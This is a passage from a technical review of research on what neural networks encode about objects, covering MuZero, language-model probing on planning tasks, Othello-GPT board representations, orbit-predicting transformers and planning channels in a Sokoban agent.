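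MuZero, the best-known system of this kind, plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games by searching through imagined moves. One network turns the board or screen into an internal state, another predicts how that state changes after each move, and a third estimates the value of the result and suggests further moves. MuZero is trained to predict rewards, values and moves, but not the board itself. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced the system, describes its internal states as "free to represent state in whatever way is relevant" to predicting values and policies.

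In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how far MuZero's learned model achieves value equivalence. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout, then compared the rewards the model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions earned. Predictions for short sequences were almost perfect. Errors grew with the length of the sequence, even when the agent chose the actions itself, and were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

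MuZero's search normally favours moves that its policy network already rates highly. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than planning with the game's true rules. The guidance apparently keeps the search where the model is accurate. The model is therefore reliable mainly for the way the agent already performs the task, rather than for the task as a whole.

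Errors in value do not show which objects the hidden states have lost. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct test, which used a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures. In 9×9 Go and the simpler board game Gomoku, the decoded stones were accurate for positions like those in recent training games. They stayed accurate for a few imagined moves but had blurred by the twentieth. The decoded pictures were worse for Atari games, where the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurry and the ball in Breakout was missing.

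This evidence is hard to interpret because Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with MuZero. The decoder's errors helped shape the hidden states, which added a training pressure to preserve visible objects that ordinary MuZero lacks. The ball may also be missing because of the decoder more than the hidden states. A ball covers very few pixels, so omitting it adds little to the decoder's error. Yet the agent scored about 359 points per game on average, which would be difficult without some record of where the ball was.

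Hu and Xu (2026) took the idea further in *VPFlow*, training a world model to predict only how close each imagined state is to a goal, measured by the number of steps between the two in recorded data. They tested it on 30 datasets of simulated movement and object handling. On the 17 that give the system a direct description of the state, it reached the goal 63.2% of the time, against 32.9% for the strongest comparable method without a world model. On the 13 that give it images, the figures were 37.6% and 27.5%. It was orders of magnitude worse at predicting its own later internal states than a version trained to predict them, but forcing it to predict them accurately lowered its success rate.

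This is good evidence that planning does not require accurate state prediction, but weaker evidence that the system lacks facts about objects. The error measures a mismatch between two internal codes, and an imagined state could be far from its target and still contain the position of every object. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) calls a world model faithful if it preserves the environment's state and changes in step with the environment under the same actions, and finds that task reward alone does not show whether a model is faithful. VPFlow also learned distances to many goals, and the more goals a system has to serve, the fewer mistaken models would let it serve them all. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) conjectures that a sufficiently rich set of goals leaves only one possible model.

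### The groupings inside language models

Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, used the theory to examine language models. They designed a text task called RePlace because they needed one in which the three groupings require different facts. Not every game meets this condition. In Othello, for instance, most of the board can be worked out from the list of legal moves.

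The model receives a description of a row of containers, the objects in them, the agent's position and the goal arrangement. In one example, the containers are Bucket A, Basket A, Basket B, Crate A and Basket C. The agent must end up holding a key from Bucket A and a letter from Basket A, and must move a beer from Basket B to Crate A. A car, a creature, a coat and a crown stay where they are. The model must list the agent's actions, each of which is moving one step left or right, grabbing an object or putting one down. Formally, each action that brings an object to its target receives a reward, other actions receive a penalty, and impossible actions receive a larger penalty.

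In this task the dynamics grouping depends on the location of every object, now and in the target arrangement. This includes the crown, which plays no part in the best plan but which the agent could pick up, unlike the car in the two-box example. Only the containers' names are irrelevant to the dynamics. The Q* grouping replaces the full list of locations with the contents of the container next to the agent and the positions, in steps from the agent, of the containers it must visit. The π* grouping uses only the next object to handle and its direction.

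Li, Cao and Cheung made two versions of the task. Gripper uses a row of containers and ordinary objects, while Cook uses a grid of rooms and ingredients. They first tested each model with two worked examples in the prompt, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 10,000 examples. With prompting alone, Llama 2 13B reached the target arrangement in 3% of Gripper problems and Mistral 7B in 2%. After fine-tuning, Llama succeeded in 88% and Mistral in 92%. On Cook, both models improved from 2% to between 85% and 86%.

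They then trained probes, which were small two-layer networks, on the activations from which the model predicts its next action. Some facts are easier to guess than others, so they converted each probe's score into a recovery rate, (x − β)/(1 − β) × 100%, where x is the score and β is what random guessing achieves. Zero means no better than guessing and 100% means perfect. The rates for Gripper, before and after fine-tuning, were:

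| Fact | Groupings that need it | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the containers | none | 21% → 18% | 18% → 18% |
| Where each object is | dynamics | 4% → 8% | 8% → 9% |
| Where each object should go | dynamics | 11% → 11% | 12% → 11% |
| What the agent should end up holding | dynamics | 7% → 6% | 6% → 6% |
| What the agent is holding | dynamics, Q* | 32% → 29% | 31% → 30% |
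| Where the agent is | dynamics, Q* | 17% → 98% | 59% → 99% |
| What is in the nearby container | Q* | 44% → 91% | 54% → 95% |
| Which containers to visit | Q* | 0% → 59% | 10% → 59% |
| Next object to handle | Q*, π* | 12% → 80% | 32% → 83% |
| Direction of the next object | π* | 18% → 92% | 46% → 92% |

Fine-tuning made the models far better at the task and made the facts that guide the next action much easier to read with probes, but the probe for where each object is stayed close to chance. Li, Cao and Cheung conclude that the models favor goal-oriented abstractions over a general state of the world. The probes for object locations and for the nearby container both had to name exactly the right set of objects, and only the nearby container became easy to read, so a difference in scoring does not explain the gap.

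What the agent is holding is an awkward case for the theory. Li, Cao and Cheung count it among the facts that the probes recovered, but its recovery rate was only about 30%, and fine-tuning did not raise it. A system that preserves the value of every action should encode what the agent is holding, since that determines whether the agent can put an object down. A system that preserves only the best action often doesn't need to encode it, as with the key. The models seem to fall somewhere between the two, and they encoded the next action best.

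The strongest evidence that the task was responsible for which facts the model represented comes from changing the task. In ordinary Gripper, an object's colour is irrelevant, and probes recovered nothing about it from a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B. In a new version, the agent had to paint some objects, so colour mattered. After fine-tuning on this version, the recovery rate was 38% for whether a nearby object was not a particular colour, which the agent needs to know before painting it, but still only 2% for objects' colours in general.

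Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on action sequences that included random legal moves did not produce a more general record either. Li, Cao and Cheung found that the average rate fell from 31% to 27% for the facts in the dynamics grouping, and from 88% to 72% for those in the π* grouping. Even the 31% overstates the rate for most of the dynamics facts, because the agent's own location, at 99%, accounts for most of that average.

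The probes behind this result read only the activations at the point where the model chooses its next action. A Transformer can also use the activations for earlier words, and Li, Cao and Cheung found the missing information there. A probe on the activations for an object's own name recovered the object's location at a rate of 96%. The model needed little computation to have this information there, because the text states where each object starts, but the finding does mean that the full state was available to the network. The model appears to leave the locations where it read them and bring forward only what the next step requires, much like the model described earlier that gathers the contents of one box only after it receives a question.

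Li, Cao and Cheung also acknowledge that their probes cannot show whether the models use the information the probes find, that the task is simple and artificial, and that the results may not hold for other models and tasks. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and most of them performed very poorly on RePlace without fine-tuning. Later work is somewhat more favourable to general representations. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports that language models partly recover a world model after fine-tuning on carefully curated data. The narrow representations found with RePlace may therefore be due as much to the fine-tuning examples as to planning itself.

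### What an agent has to carry forward

Language models that act as agents over many steps usually receive the full record of their actions and observations. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (November 2026), Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues asked how much of that record an agent needs. They replaced it with a compact state, which a short Python program updates after every step using the previous state, the last action and the new observation. The agent, built on GPT-5.6 Luna, receives only this state and the task instruction.

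They judge a state by whether the agent still succeeds. This is a looser requirement than preserving the best action, because many tasks have several good solutions and an agent may switch from one to another without harm. Let J be the rate of success and B the difference between the two agents' action probabilities, summed over the steps of the task. Chittepu and colleagues prove that

J(full record) − J(compact state) ≤ B.

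A small change in an agent's behaviour reduces its success only slightly, if at all, and even a large change may not reduce it. Preserving success is therefore a looser requirement than preserving behaviour, and an agent may be able to meet it with a smaller state.

GPT-5.6 Luna also wrote and revised the programs in an evolutionary search. Among programs that kept at least 90% of the original success rate, the search favored those that gave the agent less to read. It produced a separate program for each of ten families of tasks, six set in a simulated household (ALFWorld) and four in a simulated science laboratory (ScienceWorld). On 254 new problems, each attempted three times, agents with the compact state succeeded 81.9% of the time and agents with the full record 80.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The average amount of text agents had to read fell by up to 71% in the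 household and 57% in the laboratory.

The programs keep different facts about objects. The one for moving an object records where the agent is, the target object, what the agent is holding, which places it has searched and what phase of the task it is in. Once the agent finds the object, the program deletes its list of places left to search. The program for cleaning an object also tracks which objects are clean, and the one for studying lifespans tracks each organism's stage of development. For two task families, placing two objects and an experiment on forces, the search for programs found nothing better than keeping the last 40 steps.

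Chittepu and colleagues tested which facts mattered by hiding one kind at a time from the agent while the program kept updating them. Hiding the record of progress lowered the success rate by 36 percentage points, the record of places searched by 29, and facts about objects and containers by 16. In the cleaning task, hiding only the record of which objects were clean lowered the success rate from 73% to 4%, because the agent kept washing the same object until it ran out of steps.

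Hiding what the agent was holding lowered performance by about 9 points. In the two-box example, the agent didn't need this fact while crossing because it could check its hands on arrival. An agent that relies on a summary of the past has to keep in it anything that its next observation will not show. Limited sight can therefore force a system to store more than it needs for its next action.

A program can select facts for one task and still store them in a format that suits others. On a longer task, finding a named object in a grid of nine rooms, the program calculates the agent's position and heading from the agent's movements and records where the target was last seen. It stores the agent's position as coordinates, which would be just as useful for any other task in those rooms, but it keeps little else beyond the target, the doors and some recent failed moves. It cut the text the agent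 had to read by 95%, with no statistically significant change in success.

These states are text that the agent reads, so they show which facts are enough for a task but not what the model represents internally. The search also rewarded small states and treated each family of tasks separately, which made narrow records likely from the start. Chittepu and colleagues warn that a state sufficient for one model may omit something another needs. On the household tasks, however, they gave the same programs to a different model, Qwen-3.5-397B, and its success rate was only 1.5 percentage points lower than with the full record, a difference that could again be due to chance.

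## What models trained only to predict encode about objects

Prediction is a task with its own requirements, which can affect which facts about objects a model encodes. A model trained only to predict sequences might still seem more likely than an agent that has to deliver a key to form descriptions of objects that don't depend on a use. The agent has an obvious reason to keep some facts about objects and drop others, while the model never acts on the things the sequences describe.

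Computational mechanics, a theory of what a predictor must retain from the past, makes these requirements exact. Its central concept is the causal state, which Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, describe as the smallest summary of the past that still allows the best possible prediction. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if

P(future | h) = P(future | h′).

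A perfect predictor must distinguish two histories if they lead to different probabilities for future observations, and can otherwise treat them as the same. This resembles the dynamics grouping of states, but uses future observations instead of rewards.

### A board that nobody described

The best-known test case is the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

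Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of the squares played in Othello games, with no rules, picture of the board or mention of colour. The larger of their two training sets had 20 million games of random legal moves, so the model could learn which moves were possible but not which were good. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers removed every game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, from the training data.

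They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, misclassified at least 20% of squares. Probes with an extra layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, misclassified as few as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that such a flexible probe might itself compute the board instead of finding it in the model. But Li and colleagues also adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour, and the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

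### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler encoding of the board in the same model. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes for these labels classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the best layer, while linear probes for black and white reached 75%. On average about half the squares are filled, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed each disc's colour would also score about 75%.

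The colour probes fail because they are linear, and a disc's colour is the product of two variables. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is m × t, which is +1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of m and t gives this product, but a probe with an extra layer can calculate it.

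Any process that can combine a disc's label with whose turn it is can therefore easily recover whether the disc is black or white. The number of moves played determines whose turn it is, except after a player has had to pass. The two codes make practically the same distinctions in different formats.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) point out in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that this format suits the task, because the rule for legal moves mentions only one's own discs and the opponent's. A network that labels discs as mine or yours can use one rule on every turn, whereas one that labels them as black or white would need a version of the rule for each player. If every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player, the same moves would be legal, then and for the rest of the game, so the model doesn't need to track which side is called black to predict them.

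*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) calls this code egocentric, but Othello-GPT has no side in the game. It predicts both players' moves, and "mine" refers to whichever player moves next. The label for an untouched disc therefore switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn, much as a bee in Pengi's game can become or stop being the-bee-I-am-attacking without itself changing. Unlike Pengi's markers, each label is tied to a fixed square, so the model keeps the discs distinct.

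The "mine" and "yours" directions also affect what the model predicts. Nanda and colleagues added them to the activations in 1,000 positions to flip one disc in each. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed as errors. The intervention reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10 per position, about as few as with the more complicated method of Li and colleagues (0.12). Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

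A later check strengthens the case that training built this record. Much of the board can be inferred from the moves without working out captures, so a probe can score well even if it ignores them. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" recovered 92% of what a baseline without captures left unexplained.

The board representation explains only part of what the model does. Hazineh and colleagues found that editing it had the most effect in the middle layers and none in the last two, where probes read it almost perfectly. In models with a single layer, the board was readable but editing it did not change the moves, although these models still played legally about 95% of the time. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the full model often computed the correct moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable.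 Few squares are empty by then and many of those are legal, so simpler cues may be enough. Editing the board in these late positions still worked, with an average of 0.11 errors, which suggests that the model combines several methods.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, though the rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard also mapped one model's activations onto another's and found similarities of up to 97.2%. They regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than probes provide.

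That seems too generous, because the models are compared only with each other, never with the board. Each model had also seen only 20,000 games. After training on that many random games, the models still predicted illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time, so their activations can be similar without containing an accurate board.

### Why finding the board is not enough

A good predictor of legal moves needs nearly the whole board, because the board and the turn together determine every legal continuation of the game, and most discs can affect some later move until the board fills up. The board also looks like a free-standing description, since it records where every disc is. We would therefore expect a model to encode the board under both the task-derived view and the free-standing view, so finding it does not favour either.

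Evidence can separate the two views only if it concerns facts that a model doesn't need for its next prediction. In Othello, the legal moves at a single turn leave the colours of many discs undetermined. Suppose a row begins with an empty square, then an opponent's disc, then a disc belonging to the player about to move. That player can trap the opponent's disc by playing on the empty square, whatever the colour of the next disc in the row. That colour may not affect which moves are legal now, but it may determine whether a move is legal a few turns later.

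Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, compared squares that affected the next legal moves with squares that did not. Linear probes read the relevant squares better in every layer, and the gap widened in deeper layers. But the probes still read the irrelevant squares better than chance.

To explain why training produces a record of irrelevant squares, the researchers distinguished three ways training can strengthen a pattern of activity. The pattern may improve the next prediction. It may improve later predictions, because a transformer can use activations from earlier positions. Or it may be a side effect, because the network uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation learned for one position also runs at others.

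The researchers measured how much the next prediction, later predictions and shared weights each contributed during training to the model's record of squares irrelevant to the next prediction. The 95% confidence interval for the next prediction's contribution was −4.69 to 2.74, so it may have contributed nothing. The interval was 0.55 to 3.05 for later predictions and 2.93 to 9.91 for shared weights. The model therefore seems to record a disc on an irrelevant square mainly because discs on that square matter in other positions. The task still explains why the record exists, even though it includes more than the next prediction needs.

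Brodjian and colleagues changed the game's rules while keeping the network and training procedure the same. In one version, players could place a disc next to any of their own, and in another, discs never changed colour. They then edited the model's activations to flip a disc, either by moving the activations along a linear probe's direction or by replacing them with activations that a second network had calculated from the desired board. They scored each edit from −1, if the predicted moves still matched the original board, to +1, if they matched the edited one. The probe score is the share of errors a linear probe avoids compared with always guessing the most common state of each square.

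| Rules | Probe score | Edit along probe direction | Edit by overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Easier placement, with captures | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Easier placement, no captures | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no captures | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

Probes could read the board in every version, but editing became harder as the rules became simpler. The last row is the easiest to explain because, without captures, standard placement makes every game fill the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's square determines its colour. The model never needs to represent colour separately, and probes can read it perfectly even from an untrained network.

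With easier placement and no captures, colour does affect which moves are legal, so a causal state must include it. The editing method may be partly responsible for the failure there. When the researchers fitted the overwriting network to a single point in the game instead of all points, its score rose to +0.86. The model may store the board in a form that changes as the game goes on.

A model can also use one board representation for several sets of rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), cited by Brodjian and colleagues, trained one transformer on several Othello variants. It represented the board in largely the same way for all of them, and probes trained on one variant could be used to edit the model's board representation in another. This sharing was shown only for games that were part of the model's training.

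### Testing a predictor on new problems

A model can predict the next step almost perfectly while keeping no record of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and continues until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full. Its lack of a record causes errors only after a column has filled with 1,000 discs.

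"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes testing whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state, and different continuations after histories that lead to different states. The researchers trained transformers on directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The models chose a valid turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route, and their activations appeared to encode the taxi's location. But a street map reconstructed from the models' output contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist, and the models often failed to find valid routes when the researchers added detours.

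These tests still concern the task the model was trained on. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, introduced the inductive bias probe, which examines how a trained model generalises when it learns something new from a few examples. For Othello, the procedure is as follows:

1. Give every board a label of 0 or 1 at random, so that all move sequences leading to the same board share a label.
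2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled sequences.
3. Have this copy label other sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 different random labellings, then compare the labels that the copies give to pairs of sequences.

Because the labels are random, a copy's answer for a board it has not seen can't be right or wrong. Two measures instead test whether the copies assign labels by board. The first, respecting state, is how often a copy gives the same label to two sequences that lead to the same board. The second, distinguishing state, is based on how often it gives different labels to sequences that lead to different boards. A model that always gave the label 0 would respect state perfectly but would not distinguish any boards. Both measures are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

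The researchers also split the second measure according to whether the two boards had the same legal next moves. The results for three kinds of network trained to predict Othello moves were:

| Network | Respects boards | Distinguishes boards | Same legal moves | Different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.703 | 0.624 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Recurrent network | 0.632 | 0.797 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
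| Mamba | 0.682 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.729 |

A transformer not previously trained on Othello scored 0.708 and 0.843 on the first two measures, so learning to predict moves did not make the network more likely to treat boards as units. All the trained networks were also more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got discs wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the true one.

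They found the same pattern in a much simpler world, where an agent on a line of five positions moves left, moves right or stays where it is. All three moves are legal at the middle positions, but not at the ends. The transformer scored 0.626 at distinguishing positions with the same legal moves and 0.710 at distinguishing those with different legal moves.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models are biased towards the set of legal next tokens rather than the true state, but similarity between states could also explain the result. Positions on the line that share their legal moves are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for the other pairs, and Othello boards with the same legal moves may likewise have more discs in common. A model with an accurate record of position would probably give neighbouring positions similar labels after only a few examples, and the probe would count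 this as a failure to distinguish them.

Results on more natural new tasks are also better than the probe suggests. In the same study, models were fine-tuned to say whether black or white had more discs on the board. The transformer that had learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not. When the task was to say which half of the board had more black discs, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. Learning to predict moves therefore helped with tasks other than prediction, including ones about black and white. The inductive bias probe shows that the model does not generalise from the state of the board by default, but it does not show that the model lacks a representation of the board.

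### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A system that represented planets as bodies with masses and positions should learn to calculate this force easily. The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the force, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the researchers gave a simple method the true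 masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from its answers every time.

The original task might partly explain the failure. A heavier planet experiences a stronger force but is also harder to accelerate, and the two effects cancel. A planet's path around a much heavier sun therefore depends very little on the planet's mass, so representing that mass would barely help a model predict the path. But Vafa and colleagues included two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which is enough to determine the effect of the masses. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each affects the other's path, and the formula search returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ. The strange formulas are good evidence that the model did not apply Newton's law, but weaker evidence of what it did instead, since a formula search can turn moderate errors into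 bizarre equations.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to how the transformer was built and trained. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random starting vector, so the vectors for neighbouring bins were initially no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system. Even after training, a linear probe recovered coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Without accurate positions, a network cannot calculate accurate distances or forces.

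Liu and colleagues therefore used the coordinates themselves as input. Small errors then built up from step to step until planets fell into the sun or flew away. The researchers mostly fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training. Finally, they varied how many earlier positions the model could use.

In the model given 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less accurately (about 0.9). In the model given two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the dimensions of the ellipse less accurately (about 0.9). The researchers call the first model Keplerian, because Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian.

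Two positions suffice because of the form of Newton's laws. If x₀ is the previous position, x₁ the present one, a the acceleration and Δt the time between observations, the next position is approximately

x₂ ≈ 2x₁ − x₀ + a(Δt)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last corrects for gravity.

The equation also makes the Newtonian result less impressive. All these simulations use the same sun, and the planet's mass plays no part, so force and acceleration are equivalent. Rearranging the equation gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of the next, present and previous positions. The model receives the present and previous positions and has to output the next, so the required output nearly contains the force already. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes and did not repeat the fine-tuning test. They show that their model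 encodes force, but not that it would use force in a new task, which the original model failed to do.

### How much the architecture decides

The Keplerian and Newtonian models learned from the same orbits with the same objective, so the objective alone does not determine which facts about a planet a predictor encodes. Several summaries of the past can support good predictions, and the network's design influences which one it learns. Models with longer windows made smaller errors over many steps, so the Newtonian model was not the more accurate one. However, shortening the window also gives the model less information, and a defender of the task-derived view could reasonably call that a change of task.

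Brodjian and colleagues varied both the demands of prediction and the route that information takes through the network. In their simulated Rayworld, two discs move across a plane at constant speed. The model sees each moment as a single row of pixels, produced by rays that spread from an observer and register the nearest disc. The discs' positions and velocities would be enough to predict the next row. With 128 rays, a linear probe recovered them from the model's activations with an R² of 0.872, but editing the activations along the probe's directions to move a disc barely affected the prediction, with an edit score of −0.10. The model appears to shift and refine recent rows of pixels, which suggests that it uses how the discs look instead of where they are.

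The researchers then showed each row from a different viewpoint. The model's internal state was fixed before it received the next viewpoint, so that state had to contain the information needed to predict the row from any viewpoint. With eight rays, the score for editing the discs' positions along a linear probe's directions rose from +0.21 to +0.55. But the improvement disappeared when the researchers gave the part of the network that draws the next row access to the whole history. The new viewpoints made the discs' positions useful for prediction, but the model came to depend on an editable record of them only when its architecture required it to.

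## Objects encoded by what will be done with them

Unlike a model that only predicts, a system that acts could represent an object by how its own actions are about to affect the object, rather than by the object's position or other properties. The best-studied example is a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Planned pushes in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player moves around a walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and good play requires looking ahead.

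In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards over 250 million moves. Unlike MuZero, it has no separate component for predicting the results of moves. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board and carries them over from one move to the next. Before each move the network updates these numbers three times, using the same weights at every square.

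The researchers looked for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can be "never". Both facts depend on how the agent plays the rest of the game, so researchers can label a square only after the game is over, and a different player on the same board would produce different labels.

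The researchers trained linear probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. A probe for one square received only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square. With five possible answers (up, down, left, right or never), it had 160 weights, too few to memorise much. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the board itself. Because "never" is the right answer for most squares, they scored each of the five answers separately and averaged the scores.

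In every layer, probes trained on the network's activity did far better than probes trained on the board. Adding the activity at the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square in the activity at that square.

When the researchers drew the predicted pushes as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Often several routes grew at once from one update to the next, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, a short but blocked route appeared first, and a longer one then replaced it. The researchers also made the agent stand still for five moves at the start of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 extra updates. The probes' predictions of what the agent would later do became more accurate over those updates.

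To test whether these plans control behaviour, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's "never" direction to the network's activity along the short route, and the direction for the first step of the long route to the square where it begins. The edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. There were 200 levels with alternative routes for the agent and 200 with alternative routes for a box, each set consisting of 25 designs in eight rotated or reflected versions. The success rates, with random directions of similar size as a control, were:

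| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls for the agent's route varied widely. In the last layer their standard deviation was 37.9 percentage points, so some random directions must have worked quite often. Disturbing activity along the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid that route. The result for boxes in the last layer is harder to explain this way, because random directions almost never worked there.

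A state that means "the next box here goes right" predicts how a box will move, and the edits show that the state also helps cause that move. This makes it close to what Clark called an action-oriented representation.

### The rule for moving a box

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the 96 channels of a network of the same design without relying on probes. A channel is one of the 32 numbers a layer holds for each square, taken across the whole board. Twenty channels store future box movements, 10 store the agent's own movements, and 29 combine several directions. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push one box right across a square and later push another down across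 it.

Over 10,000 moves, editing the box-movement channels changed the agent's next move 86.3% of the time, and editing the agent-movement channels changed it 53.2% of the time. The agent-movement channels have less effect because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. While it is pushing, the plan for the box determines the move. The network's plans are in terms of actions, but they are largely about where objects will go.

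The researchers also found how the network extends routes. Let R(x, y) be the value of a "box right" channel at column x and row y. In simplified form, the network extends a route forwards from a box by adding w × R(x, y) to R(x + 1, y), where w is a positive weight, and backwards from a target by adding w × R(x, y) to R(x − 1, y). The one-column shift matches the effect of pushing a box to the right, so Taufeeque and colleagues describe these weights as part of a learned transition model, the p(s′ | s, a) of a world model.

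Other weights pass activity from the channel for one direction to the channel for another, which lets a route turn. These weights are smaller, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a route and remove its last steps, which allows an alternative to form.

The plan depends more closely on the task than the rule does. It exists in the network's activity, concerns one level and depends on the goal of getting boxes onto targets. It doesn't record which box is which, but the game doesn't require this because any box can go on any target. The rule is stored in the weights and applies to every box on every square. After training on 10 × 10 boards, the network could solve a 40 × 40 level once the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which kept longer routes stable.

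Bush and colleagues likewise found that their network formed plans in levels unlike those in its training, including some with extra boxes and targets, some where walls appeared or disappeared during play, and some with no agent on the board. These plans can't have been memorised solutions. The results show that the encoding works in many situations, but they don't show that it can serve other tasks, because the goal stayed the same.

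The studies also do not show that the network represents boxes only through future pushes. Bush and colleagues chose their main concepts beforehand because they seemed useful for planning, and a probe can detect only the concepts it is trained to detect. Testing for the boxes' present positions would reveal little, because the input already contains them. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel and found eight that mainly represent the locations of targets. Some of these channels also represent boxes or the agent.

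They then compared how much the channels matter by erasing what each had stored from earlier moves. Erasing the 59 channels that hold plans reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. However, the network receives the whole board again before every move and can recalculate the objects' positions immediately. The test therefore shows that the network needs to keep its plans from one move to the next, but not that positions are less important.

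### What an agent can do

The Sokoban plans record what the agent will do, which changes with the goal. But the agent is able to do the same things whatever its goal, so a representation could be based on possible actions without depending on any one task.

Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, make this idea precise by adapting Gibson's concept of affordances to reinforcement learning. They start with the intent of an action, which is the result that the action is supposed to have. Formally, an intent I_a gives, for each state s, the probabilities of the next states that action a should produce. The action satisfies its intent in s to degree ε if

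d(I_a(s), P(· | s, a)) ≤ ε,

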